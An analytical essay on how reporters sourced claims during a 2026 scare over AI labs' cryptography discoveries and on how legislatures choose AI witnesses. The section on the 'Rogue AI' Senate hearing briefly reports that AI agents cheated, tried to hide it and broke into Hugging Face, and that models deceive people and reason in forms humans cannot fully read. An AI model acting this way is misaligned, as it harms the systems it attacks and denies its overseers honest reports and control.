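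Reporters can also invent a dispute by pairing two people answering different questions. They did this repeatedly in late 2026 during a scare about encryption.

### The encryption scare, day by day

The rumours mostly concerned RSA, an encryption method that protects much of the internet. RSA is secure as long as nobody can quickly split a very large number into the two primes that produced it. A big enough quantum computer could do that, so governments were already planning to replace RSA with post-quantum cryptography. Two of the new American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

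Much of the confusion came from treating two separate sets of discoveries by AI companies as one. Anthropic had found a theoretical attack on some lattice problems and published it on November 30. Anthropic and OpenAI had each found weaknesses in cryptography now in use, and they are still withholding the details.

Anthropic shared the lattice results with several outside cryptographers on November 16, according to *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), to which those cryptographers belong. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, an MIT professor and CIRG member, hosted a closed meeting about the work that month, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Cryptography Breakthroughs Spark Confusion, Government Warnings* (2026). Nothing public suggests that the outsiders who knew about the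 lattice attack also knew about the other findings.

The story became public on November 25, when Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote on his blog that he was "virtually certain, from multiple reliable sources," that AI companies had "one or more bombshells" relevant to codebreaking. He also wrote that some new algorithms would break systems in use. America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026), a page that tracked the claims, quotes the post with its caveats that Aaronson hadn't seen the work and was "much, much less confident about the specific nature of those bombshells."

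Aaronson is a leading theorist of quantum computing and used to work for OpenAI, so he was well placed to hear such things and understand them. But a reader couldn't tell how independent his sources were. If they had all heard about the same briefing, then by Goldman's argument they would count as little more than one source.

The first dismissal by a named specialist seems to have appeared the same day. The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) reported that the technology chief of Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency, doubted that encryption had been completely broken. On November 26, BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) named him as Charles Guillemet and gave his reasoning about six mathematics papers from Google Research, which some people had identified as the rumour's origin. Guillemet pointed out that the papers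 only proved, without relying on unproven assumptions, how long an existing factoring method takes. They contained no faster method. His answer was sound for Google's papers but had no bearing on unpublished work at other companies.

BigGo Finance also reported that Aaronson had said OpenAI or Anthropic might be able to factor large numbers in polynomial time on ordinary computers, meaning that the work would grow fairly slowly as the numbers got longer. This claim was far more specific than anything Aaronson would vouch for.

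Aaronson's *Every call* (2026), posted on November 27, is an imagined telephone conversation with a writer for a financial newsletter. In it, he said he had specific information that the labs would soon release a major theoretical result that posed no imminent danger to systems in use. He had also heard rumours of dangerous breaks, which he felt "forced to take" seriously but knew nothing specific about. That evening, EconoTimes published *Aaronson Rejects Rumors of Practical RSA-Breaking Factoring Method* (2026). Within two days, readers could have seen Aaronson described both as the source of the factoring rumour and as the expert who had debunked it, although neither description fits his post.

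The rumour grew over the weekend of November 28 and 29. The Guardian ran a headline about "'bombshell' revelations that could cause global chaos," although it noted in the article that no AI company had announced anything about encryption. Elon Musk said he was hearing "from a few people" that a lab might have cracked RSA-2048, a common form of RSA encryption with 2,048-bit keys. Musk runs an AI company, but he gave no sign of having seen any evidence. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, said it had no specific, actionable information about an immediate practical threat. The statement was careful, but Coinbase had good reason to want its customers to stay calm, and any company that hadn't been briefed could have said the same.

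That same weekend, Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to the website of the new review group, CIRG. The site listed 21 cryptographers and a "forthcoming statement." On Sunday Weis wrote that CIRG was "an independent review group for cryptography work, not an Anthropic group," according to Otto's *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (2026). Otto noted that the website did not explain how the group would choose incidents or publish findings, or whether it had any formal authority. Anthropic did not answer his questions. The members could have calmed the public more than anyone else that weekend, but their promise of a statement made people more suspicious.

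Whether CIRG was independent depends on how the word is defined. Its listed members come from universities on three continents and a few companies, and serve in a personal capacity. No public evidence shows that Anthropic controlled what they wrote. But Anthropic decided which members saw the results and when, and readers first heard of the group from an Anthropic employee. Some members also had a stake in the subject. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, for example, helped design both of the standards that the attack concerned. People who understand lattices and have no such ties are hard to find, so a reporter should have quoted the members and described their ties.

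### From the review group's statement to the labs' confession

The title of the lattice paper leaked on the morning of November 30. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur whom Anthropic had briefed, had posted a hash of the title, a fingerprint of the text that would have let him prove later that he had known it. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) describes with some amusement how someone used AI models to guess plausible titles until one matched. Anyone who understood the title could then see that the paper concerned quantum attacks on lattices, not RSA. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had seen a "very significant" result, also said that it did not concern RSA.

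Germany's federal cybersecurity agency said it was reviewing claims that RSA-2048 had been broken. Tangermann (2026), in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*, reported this accurately in the text, but the headline said the agency "Warns RSA May Have Been Cracked," although reviewing a rumour doesn't mean endorsing it. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rumors of AI Cryptography Breakthrough Spark Frenzy* (2026), MIT Technology Review published an explainer that day tracing the factoring story back to Aaronson's post and urging caution.

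Anthropic released four papers at about six in the evening, and CIRG published its statement. The main paper describes a quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems. Its running time grows much more slowly with problem size than that of earlier attacks, but at the sizes used in practice it needs vastly more computation. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards.

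An attack can be a breakthrough and still be harmless, as an invented example shows. Suppose the best old attack on a problem of size *n* takes 2^(*n*/2) steps, and a new one takes *n*^(10 log₂ *n*), which equals 2^(10 (log₂ *n*)²). At *n* = 256, the old attack takes 2¹²⁸ steps and the new one takes 2⁶⁴⁰. At *n* = 4,096, the old attack takes 2²⁰⁴⁸ steps and the new one takes 2¹⁴⁴⁰, so the new one is faster. The two American standards fix *n* at 256 and get extra security by using more components of that size, so they never reach the sizes at which an attack like this one would be faster.

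Well-informed sources could therefore describe the result in ways that sounded contradictory. Aaronson wrote that some of the main forms of post-quantum cryptography "are not really 'post-quantum' at all," but explained that nobody was in danger yet. CIRG recommended that organisations keep moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old systems with far less effort than the new ones. It also expected researchers to improve the attack and wanted more standards based on different mathematics. This request is some evidence of the group's independence, since specialists who only wanted to protect their own designs would be unlikely to ask for alternatives.

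On December 1 most coverage was reassuring. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), written for the security firm Trail of Bits, told organisations already using the lattice standards to do nothing for now, since a hurried change could introduce mistakes. Ryan could work from the published papers, and others could check his reasoning against them. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) also explained the lattice result well. But it said the panel itself had concluded that the work contained no new attacks by conventional computers on widely used lattice systems. CIRG's statement had attributed this to Anthropic: "Anthropic said it found no improvement." The panel considered this meaningful evidence, but only Anthropic knew how thoroughly it had used its models to search for such attacks.

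Ben Recht, a machine-learning researcher, went further in *Cryptopocalypse* (2026), calling the paper "a total nothing result" and blaming Anthropic, Aaronson and others for a needless panic. He was right that the lattice attack endangered nobody, and he fairly argued that Anthropic could have prevented much of the speculation by publishing earlier. But he also assumed that the rumours had been only about the published papers, an assumption that proved false the next day.

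On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US government cybersecurity bodies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use." The officials added that the discoveries did "not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The NSA separately told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption.

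These warnings can be reconciled because the joint statement was for everyone, while the NSA was addressing people who protect military and classified secrets from foreign intelligence services. An enemy can record encrypted messages now and read them years later, so a weakness that hardly matters to a shop may be urgent for an army. The wording of the joint statement is also consistent with the NSA's warning, because a threat can be immediate without being widespread. A reporter who had asked each agency whom it was advising could have explained this briefly.

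The subheading of Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) gave many readers a confused account by putting the officials' assurance next to a line about researchers who "expect attacks to improve." That expectation seems to come from CIRG's statement, which was about lattices. The officials were talking about cryptography already in use, and their remedy was to adopt the new standards faster. A reader who took both to be about the same cryptography could have concluded that the government was urging everyone to adopt the standards that AI had just weakened.

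The next morning, December 3, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. This was true if "cracked" meant a practical break, but the government had just said that AI companies had found something. NIST (2026), which sets the post-quantum standards, said the same day that it had assessed the recent research and remained confident in the standards. The Financial Times, where a columnist had earlier called Aaronson's first post "very annoying," also reported that day that unpublished findings from OpenAI and Anthropic had prompted the warnings.

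The Financial Times had also found a well-placed source in Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed. Whitehouse said the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate threat, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. He had no product to sell, but his information came from the NSA, so his confirmation was only partly independent.

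On December 5 the two companies confirmed the report. In their joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, that the post-quantum standards were unaffected, and that the findings were unrelated to the lattice papers. They had consulted the government on what to disclose and when. They refused to publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries, and they planned to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027.

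The companies' promise to change their systems is more persuasive than their statements, because keeping it costs them money and anyone they do business with can see whether they do. Without the missing dates, outsiders can't tell how long the companies and officials knew that one of the rumours was partly true while experts who had not been told were publicly dismissing it.

Some of the confusion continued after the scare ended. On December 7, Newsroom America's summary of a later MIT Technology Review article described Anthropic's result as a way "to crack lattice-based cryptography," given a large enough quantum computer. This description is too broad, because the attack applied to certain structured lattices, and Anthropic's other papers had strengthened the case for unstructured ones.

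### Which rumour was false

Afterwards some people called the whole scare overblown, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, replied that "these were more than rumors." At least five claims were circulating, and some held up better than others, so each side can support its case by choosing which ones to cite.

| Claim | Who doubted it first, or most clearly | What became public by December 7 |
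|---|---|---|
| Google's six papers contain a faster way to factor | Guillemet, reported on November 26 | They analyse an existing method |
| A lab can factor large numbers in polynomial time | The Defiant found no public confirmation on November 25 | No lab has announced such a method |
| A lab has broken RSA-2048 | Kobeissi said only that the result he had seen did not concern RSA | The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break it |
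| Anthropic's lattice attack endangers encryption in use | Aaronson, on November 27, before publication; CIRG on November 30 | It is far too expensive to use |
| Labs are withholding findings that weaken cryptography in use | Recht, by implication, on December 1 | US agencies confirmed it on December 2, and the labs on December 5 |

Guillemet was right about the papers he had read. His broader doubt about a complete break also looks sound so far, since officials and the companies describe weaknesses but no immediate threat. Aaronson was right that the labs had important results, and his caveats were better than the headlines based on his posts. His prediction that some new algorithms would break deployed systems is still open, because nobody outside a small group knows how serious the weaknesses are. Aaronson might have alarmed readers much less if he had started with what he didn't know.

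Financial markets can't settle the question either. In December, Bloomingbit reported in *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* that Bitcoin's price had fallen sharply. The fall may have been a reaction to the scare, but cryptocurrency prices often fall sharply for other reasons, and Bitcoin protects its transactions with elliptic-curve cryptography, not RSA. Anyone who claims the news caused the fall should at least show that the price moved within minutes of a particular report and that comparable investments did not. Even then, the fall would only reflect traders' fears, which can't establish what the labs had found.

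### A sourcing procedure

Most errors in this case came from losing track of which claim a source was discussing and how the source knew about it. A reporter could avoid many of them with the following steps, the first three of which take only a few minutes.

1. Write the claim as a sentence that could turn out to be false. "AI has broken encryption" is too vague. "A company can work out a 2,048-bit RSA key on ordinary computers" is either true or not.
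2. List who could know. On November 29 that meant staff at the two companies, the officials they had told and, for the lattice result only, the cryptographers Anthropic had briefed. Musk and Coinbase were not obviously on the list.
3. Ask every source what they saw for themselves and who told them the rest. Count people who heard it from the same person or meeting as one source.
4. Ask what the source has agreed not to discuss. Aaronson said openly that he couldn't reveal more on the record, which told readers how to take his silence. Officials and briefed experts may be bound in the same way without mentioning it.
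5. Put the same question to someone with access and to a specialist without it. The first can say what the result is, and the second can say whether the explanation makes sense and what it leaves out.
6. Write down exactly what a denial covers. "I have seen no evidence," "this paper is harmless" and "nobody has found anything" are three different statements, and during the scare hardly anyone was in a position to make the third.
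7. If a panel has reviewed the evidence, find out who convened it, who supplied the material and what it did not examine. CIRG assessed attacks on lattices, so its reassurance did not extend to everything else the labs might have found.
8. Compare the headline with the most cautious thing the source said. If Aaronson or the German agency would not recognise their own position in it, change it.
9. When a new document appears, reread the earlier story. Articles that had declared the danger over on December 1 needed a note at the top on December 2.

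A reporter who had followed these steps on November 29 would have written, "A computer scientist with contacts at AI companies expects them to publish a theoretical codebreaking result soon, and says it poses no imminent danger to systems in use. He has also heard rumours of more dangerous discoveries but has no specific information about them, and no company has confirmed any." This story would have been duller than the ones that spread, but it would have needed no correction a week later.

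## How legislatures choose witnesses

Unlike a reporter on deadline, a congressional committee can plan a hearing weeks ahead, question witnesses under oath and subpoena people who refuse to come. But the politician who chooses the witnesses often already has a view on the subject and wants the hearing to support it.

### How Congress fills a witness table

The chair of a committee, who belongs to the majority party, has the final say over its witnesses. Before the chair decides, staff usually look for candidates and majority members suggest names, according to *How Are Politicians Informed?* by Ban, Park and You. Since 1970 the rules have let the minority party call its own witnesses on at least one day of each hearing. In practice the minority usually gets one seat on a panel of four or five.

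Staff tend to start with people and organisations they know or can easily find, such as earlier witnesses, think tanks, trade associations and companies with an office in Washington. Staff often have little time. In Rad AI's *Less Hype, More Help*, an executive at the company, which makes AI tools for radiologists, recalls that the Senate asked him to testify only about a week before a hearing in March 2026. OpenAI said that its chief executive, Sam Altman, received an invitation on a Friday for a hearing the following Wednesday, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Short notice favours people with testimony ready and staff to help, while someone like a virologist with a laboratory to run may have to decline.

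A well-known employer on a witness list can also mislead. Muro (2026), of the Brookings Institution, and Pannu (2025), of Johns Hopkins University, both told Congress that they were speaking for themselves and not for their employers (*Written statement*; *Testimony of Jassi Pannu, MD*).

Disclosure rules cover only some of a witness's interests. The House of Representatives requires witnesses from outside government to file a CV and to list federal grants, federal contracts and payments from foreign governments that relate to the hearing. They must also say whether they are a director, officer or adviser of an organisation with an interest in the subject. The Senate leaves disclosure rules to its committees. Shares in an AI company and grants from private foundations probably matter most in a hearing on AI risk, but neither chamber requires every witness to disclose them, so a member who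 wants to know has to ask.

### Select committees in Britain

British select committees usually begin by publishing their questions and inviting anyone to send written evidence, most of which they publish. Members and staff can read the submissions before deciding whom to question in person, so a little-known penetration tester can be invited because of a good submission. Members of the House of Commons elect most committee chairs by secret ballot. Committees also try to agree on a single report across party lines, which gives chairs less reason to call witnesses from only one side.

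An open call for evidence, like a survey with a low response rate, overrepresents people with a strong reason to reply. Companies, campaign groups and researchers whose funders reward influence on policy have much more reason to reply than a busy incident responder does.

Select committees can also hire specialist advisers, usually academics, who suggest witnesses and questions and help members judge the answers. An adviser makes it harder for a witness to bluff, but the committee also has to choose the adviser. Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist who had publicly doubted that AI threatens human survival, advised the House of Lords committee that studied large language models in 2023 and 2024. The committee concluded that government policy had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety. Wooldridge or the evidence may have persuaded the members, or they may already have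 leaned toward that view when they chose him. A second adviser, from alignment research, could have told them which of his judgments other specialists dispute.

### What kinds of witnesses Congress calls

Ban and colleagues collected records of 74,082 congressional hearings from 1960 to 2018 and sorted their 755,540 witnesses by affiliation. A quarter were federal officials, 17 percent came from businesses and their trade associations, and 8 percent came from think tanks and universities. The average hearing had about ten witnesses. The AI hearings described below had three to five, so a single invitation could change the balance of a panel.

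Committees invited more officials, academics and think-tank researchers to hearings that concerned no particular bill, and more unions, trade associations and membership groups to hearings on a specific bill. Ban and colleagues think chairs look for expert advice before they commit to a policy, and afterwards want to know who will support or oppose it. If so, a scientist who contacts a committee only once there is a bill is probably too late.

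Committees also called more federal officials when one party held both Congress and the White House. When control was divided, they called more witnesses from think tanks, universities and Congress's own staff.

Ban and colleagues also tested whether these groups provide different information by counting words associated with analysis in House hearing transcripts. Federal officials and researchers used the largest proportion of these words, and ordinary citizens and religious representatives used the smallest. The gap between officials and citizens was about 32 words in an average testimony of 1,923. This gap is small, and false testimony can contain the same words as true testimony, so the count is weak evidence about who informs Congress best.

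Their most useful result for AI concerns the Office of Technology Assessment, whose staff advised Congress on science and technology until a new Republican majority closed it in 1995. Ban and colleagues compared committees that had relied heavily on Congress's internal experts with committees that had not. After the closure, the first group called far fewer technical and scientific witnesses, even though losing internal experts gave them more need of outside ones. The most likely explanation is that finding an expert takes some expertise. Staff who can hold a conversation with virologists, an ability Collins and Evans would call interactional expertise, know which virologist to invite.

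### Six Senate hearings on AI

That study ends before Congress took much interest in AI risk. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examines six AI oversight hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach writes that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry," but her figures conflict. She counts 21 witnesses when describing her methods, but in her results industry representatives made up "ten of sixteen participants," or 62.5 percent. Ten of 21 would be 47.6 percent.

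Her appendix names 21 people, so 21 appears to be the right total. Three of the hearings had three witnesses each and three had four. No combination of whole hearings adds up to 16, so Leach can't have got that number just by leaving out a hearing.

The share also depends on how a researcher codes people with two affiliations. The table uses the labels in Leach's appendix.

| Who counts as the technology industry | Witnesses, of 21 | Share |
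|---|---|---|
| People with no other label | 8 | 38.1% |
| Also Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, labelled both academia and industry | 10 | 47.6% |
| Also Margaret Mitchell, labelled both AI ethics research and industry | 11 | 52.4% |
| Also Helen Toner and William Saunders, labelled formerly industry | 13 | 61.9% |

A stricter coder could add David Evan Harris, who used to work at Meta, and get 67 percent.

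The first row best shows how many witnesses had a technology company's interests to protect. The last row is closer to a count of witnesses with inside experience of the industry. It would be a poor measure of industry influence because it includes Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and Saunders, a former employee, who both came to criticise the company.

Even the eight people in the first row had different interests. Three ran firms that sell deepfake-detection tools and gain when legislators worry about deepfakes. Another three witnesses, whom Leach counts separately, represented publishers and broadcasters that wanted AI companies to pay for using their work. Including them brings the business total to 11, or 52 percent of witnesses. In Ban and colleagues' data, business supplied 26 percent of witnesses, excluding federal officials and people from Congress. The AI hearings relied on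 business about twice as heavily as usual, though committees that consider regulating an industry normally hear a lot from it.

Leach also found three shared assumptions in the testimony: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop its development, and American companies that build it are serving the country's interests. She notes that Altman told the subcommittee he hoped AI would one day help to cure cancer and tackle climate change, but that current systems could not. At the next hearing the chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, listed both among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that caveat.

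Leach is less convincing when she attributes such assumptions to industry. The most extravagant claim about benefits, that advanced AI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion, came from Stuart Russell, who had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Leach also doesn't count how often each kind of witness expressed an assumption, or check whether the senators already held it.

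### Meetings behind closed doors

Legislators hear from many experts outside public hearings. In autumn 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three colleagues held nine closed meetings called AI Insight Forums, with more than 150 participants in all. Guests at the first included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Altman and other technology executives, along with union and civil rights leaders and a few researchers. Critics complained that executives dominated the guest list and that the public could not watch senators question them. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, refused to attend.

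Later forums had a wider mix. One on catastrophic risk brought alignment researchers together with skeptics, including Andrew Ng, who wrote his one-in-ten-million illustration for it. The participants' written statements are public, but there is no public transcript, so readers can't tell whether anyone in the room challenged Ng's numbers. Schumer's group published its policy proposals in May 2024, and a coalition of critics replied with a "shadow report" arguing that the proposals favoured industry. The forums had 150 participants in total, but that doesn't show that the senators gave them equal weight.

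Private briefings by safety advocates have the same drawback. In September 2026, neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Ajeya Cotra and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, gave legislators one such briefing. Legislators can ask basic questions in private without embarrassment. But all three speakers had already warned publicly about losing control of AI, so their agreement added little by Goldman's standard, and opposing witnesses cannot respond to a briefing that has no public record.

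AI companies often meet lawmakers outside hearings. Altman declined to appear at Hawley's public hearing on September 30, 2026, but OpenAI told Roll Call that it had met dozens of times with members of both parties in recent weeks. The day before the hearing, President Trump and the Speaker of the House met AI executives in private. Counts of hearing witnesses omit these meetings, so they probably understate industry's access to Congress.

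### Hearings on biological weapons and cyberattacks

Dario Amodei made his best-known warning to Congress in July 2023, at the second of the six hearings Leach studied. He said that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that people can't find with a search engine or in a textbook. He said AI models could already supply some of that knowledge, though unreliably, and he saw a substantial risk that they would supply all of it within two or three years.

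Amodei trained as a biophysicist, and he said Anthropic had worked on the question with biosecurity specialists for six months. But he also ran an AI company, and the other two witnesses, Bengio and Russell, are computer scientists. Nobody on the panel worked with pathogens or studied weapons programmes, so senators had no one to ask whether a lack of knowledge was what had stopped attackers.

The period Amodei named has now ended. As he expected, models outscored virologists on written tests, but they gave beginners no detectable advantage in the 2025 laboratory trial. He was a good witness on how fast the models would improve, but the Senate needed a second one on what that improvement would allow people to do.

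On December 17, 2025, two House subcommittees held a joint hearing on cybersecurity, a month after Anthropic reported that Chinese hackers had used its model for espionage. The transcript, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), lists four witnesses: the head of Anthropic's team for testing dangerous capabilities, a vice president of Google, the chief executive of the security company Quantum XChange, and Michael Coates, an investor who had once run security at Twitter.

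The chairman, Andy Ogles, said the hearing's subject also included quantum computing and cloud services. In his opening statement he warned that China was using automated tools to scan networks and manage stolen credentials, but he didn't mention Anthropic's report. Practitioners had complained that outsiders could not check that report. The witnesses included Anthropic's own expert and a former security chief, but no investigator from an organisation the hackers had attacked.

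The same day, another House subcommittee heard testimony from Pannu on AI and biology. Pannu is a physician who has worked on AI at Google and now studies biosecurity, so she can explain each field to people in the other. She told members that developers often release specialised biological design models without basic safety checks, and that these models get less attention than chatbots. She wanted Congress to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, define which biological models are dangerous enough to need oversight.

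Pannu also said that AI uplift "increases the number of users capable of carrying out a bioweapons attack." This was a reasonable definition of the worry, but a member could easily have mistaken it for a finding. At the time, the results of the laboratory trial had not yet appeared.

### Two Senate hearings in 2026

The choice of witnesses can decide what a hearing is about. Two Senate subcommittees held hearings on AI seven months apart, and the topics they discussed barely overlapped.

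The first hearing, on March 3, was titled "Less Hype, More Help: AI That Improves Safety, Productivity, and Care." The Senate Commerce Committee announced that witnesses would "highlight real-world AI success stories" (*Senator Budd Announces Subcommittee Hearing on March 3rd*, 2026). Three came from companies that sell AI products: Rad AI, Siemens and the robot maker Agility Robotics. The fourth was Mark Muro, who studies regional economies at Brookings. The chairman, Ted Budd, opened by saying that AI would "undoubtedly" bring significant improvements in Americans' quality of life (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026).

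"Safety" in the hearing's title meant safer workplaces and fewer medical errors. Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026) describes testimony about AI that spots torn arteries and helps coordinate stroke care. These are real benefits, and the people who build such systems can explain them well. Muro criticized the United States for missing its goal of doubling federal spending on AI research. Budd asked all four witnesses whether better access to government data would help them, which they were well placed to answer.

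The panel was less useful for testing the success stories. Brittany Ng of Siemens reported that industrial AI had halved machine downtime and achieved 99.99 percent accuracy in quality control. If one part in 10,000 is faulty, a system that approves every part is also 99.99 percent accurate. An independent engineer would have asked how many faulty parts the system caught. The panel also lacked anyone who investigates medical errors, although ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, had ranked the misuse of chatbots in health care first on its list of hazards for 2026.

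Hawley chaired the second hearing, "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks," on September 30. Three weeks earlier he had written to Altman to open an investigation into the break-in at Hugging Face, and had called OpenAI's handling of its cyber test "reckless," according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). After Altman declined to testify, five people did: Chris Painter of METR; Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research; Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project; Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos; and Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University.

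Painter had the most direct evidence because METR had investigated the break-in. He called it "just an offshoot" of the agents' effort to hide their cheating (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). He also asked for more public disclosure of what leading models can do and of incidents involving them (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

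Hobbhahn and Kokotajlo used the incident to argue about the future. Hobbhahn said that models already deceive people while pursuing other goals, and that researchers had seen a model reason in a form humans could not fully understand. He recommended that the law require independent evaluators inside AI companies. That would create work for organisations like his own, Apollo, which OpenAI named as one of its embedded evaluators six weeks later.

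In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, former OpenAI researcher Kokotajlo (2026) put the chance that companies will automate the whole AI research process by the end of 2028 at about 50 percent, which he called a personal guess. He also proposed that OpenAI and Anthropic cut the share of their computing power that goes to AI research from about half to, for example, 10 percent, which he expected to slow them significantly. This would reduce research computing fivefold at first, but if a company's total computing power doubled every year, the 10 percent share would match the original amount after about 2.3 years (log₂ 5). A specialist in computing supply could have told senators how fast the total is likely to grow.

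Gaudette described a different threat, in which a person carries out the attack and AI is "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry" without necessarily inventing new ways to attack industrial systems. At a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, an AI system had pointed an intruder toward the network that runs the plant and rapidly tried thousands of passwords. The attempt failed because the utility had replaced its default passwords. Gaudette told senators that many small and midsize American utilities lack the staff, money and monitoring they need. He asked for a clear federal contact for utilities under attack and better laws on sharing information about attacks. Dragos sells monitoring to such operators, so he had an interest too, but senators could check his claims with the utilities.

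An example with invented numbers shows why his account leads to different remedies. Suppose an intruder working by hand can try ten utilities a month, and 5 percent of utilities still use default passwords. The intruder can expect to break into 0.5 utilities a month, or 50 if AI raises the number tried to 1,000. A law that makes AI developers block such requests is meant to reduce the number of utilities the intruder can try. Helping utilities change their passwords until only 0.5 percent use the defaults would cut the expected break-ins from 50 to five, even if the intruder uses a model with no safeguards. But new passwords would do little against agents like those in the Hugging Face case, which found flaws for themselves, and Gaudette's remedies don't address why a model would attack on its own.

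The senators spent much of their time on whether China would restrain its AI development, a question none of the five witnesses had come to answer. Joni Ernst and Gary Peters worried that China would not slow down if America did. Ruben Gallego doubted that a government that censors the internet so heavily would let AI agents operate unchecked. Either side could be right, and a specialist in Chinese technology policy would have been a better judge than an alignment researcher or a lawyer.

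The table compares the witness lists for these hearings, the December hearing on cybersecurity and another in June 2026. The House Homeland Security Committee's *The AI Security Landscape* lists the June witnesses. The last column is a judgment about who could have filled the largest gap.

| Hearing | Witnesses came from | What they were best placed to discuss | Who was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
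| House, December 17, 2025 (cybersecurity) | Anthropic, Google, Quantum XChange, Seven Hill Ventures | Companies' own systems, security products | An investigator for an organisation that AI-assisted hackers had attacked |
| Senate, March 3, 2026 ("Less Hype, More Help") | Rad AI, Siemens, Agility Robotics, Brookings | Uses of AI in hospitals and factories | Someone who investigates failures in those places |
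| House, June 4, 2026 (AI security) | Google, Frontier Model Forum, Corridor Security, Electronic Frontier Foundation | Attacks that companies see, industry practice, civil liberties | An operator of power or water systems |
| Senate, September 30, 2026 ("Rogue AI") | METR, Apollo Research, AI Futures Project, Dragos, Georgetown University | Why agents attack, utilities' defences, legal liability | OpenAI and Hugging Face, a specialist on China |

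Ban and colleagues found that committees call more federal officials when one party holds both Congress and the White House. Republicans held both during these four hearings, yet none of the 17 witnesses was a federal official. Four hearings are too few to overturn a pattern drawn from thousands, but CAISI was an obvious place to look for a witness because it has tested leading companies' models and doesn't sell any.

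The two Senate hearings also show that the type of hearing is an imperfect guide to a chair's motives. Ban and colleagues treat a hearing that isn't about a bill before the committee as a sign that the chair still wants to learn. Neither hearing was about such a bill, but Budd had announced that he wanted success stories, and Hawley had announced a liability bill the day before his witnesses spoke.

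### From testimony to bills

Organisations that testify like to cite bills that contain what they asked for. The table matches some recommendations from these hearings with similar proposals in Congress.

| Recommendation | Witness and date | Similar proposal | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| License developers of powerful AI | Altman, May 2023 | Blumenthal and Hawley's framework for an AI law, September 2023 | Testimony |
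| Test advanced models for dangerous capabilities | Amodei, July 2023 | Hawley and Blumenthal's bill for a testing programme in the Department of Energy, 2025 | Testimony |
| Regulate the synthesis of genes | Pannu, December 2025 | Securing Gene Synthesis Act, 2023 | Proposal |
| Put independent evaluators inside AI companies | Hobbhahn, September 30, 2026 | A House bill requiring independent security audits, July 2026 | Proposal |
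| Make developers liable for harm by AI agents | Ohm, September 30, 2026 | Hawley's liability bill, announced September 29, 2026 | Proposal |

In the last three rows, the testimony can't have inspired the proposal, because the proposal already existed. Two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible for the break-in, Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reported the audit bill and another bill that would let federal authorities halt AI models. Both bills were more than two months old when Hobbhahn spoke.

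The first two rows are more plausible cases of influence, since Blumenthal and Hawley led the subcommittee that heard Altman and Amodei. But at the hearing where Altman proposed licensing, IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. The senators heard both proposals and took up Altman's, so something besides the testimony must have helped them choose. Other politicians had called for a federal AI agency before Altman did, and many people recommended testing in the two years between Amodei's appearance and the bill.

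Altman later changed his mind about licensing, the proposal that did most to get AI companies accused of regulatory capture. At his first major hearing of Trump's second term, he said that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous," as noted in thezvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*. He knew at least as much about AI by then as he had in 2023, so he probably changed his position more because of politics and business than because of new evidence about the risk. Legislators who had adopted licensing on his advice as an expert would have had to choose between his earlier and later views.

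Witnesses' influence on a bill is hard to prove, mainly because chairs choose witnesses who share their aims. Suppose a chair has already settled the main provisions of a bill and invites five people who make ten recommendations in total. If she picked them because they mostly agree with her, eight of the ten might match the bill. The witnesses could then report that Congress had taken 80 percent of their advice, even if their testimony had not changed the bill.

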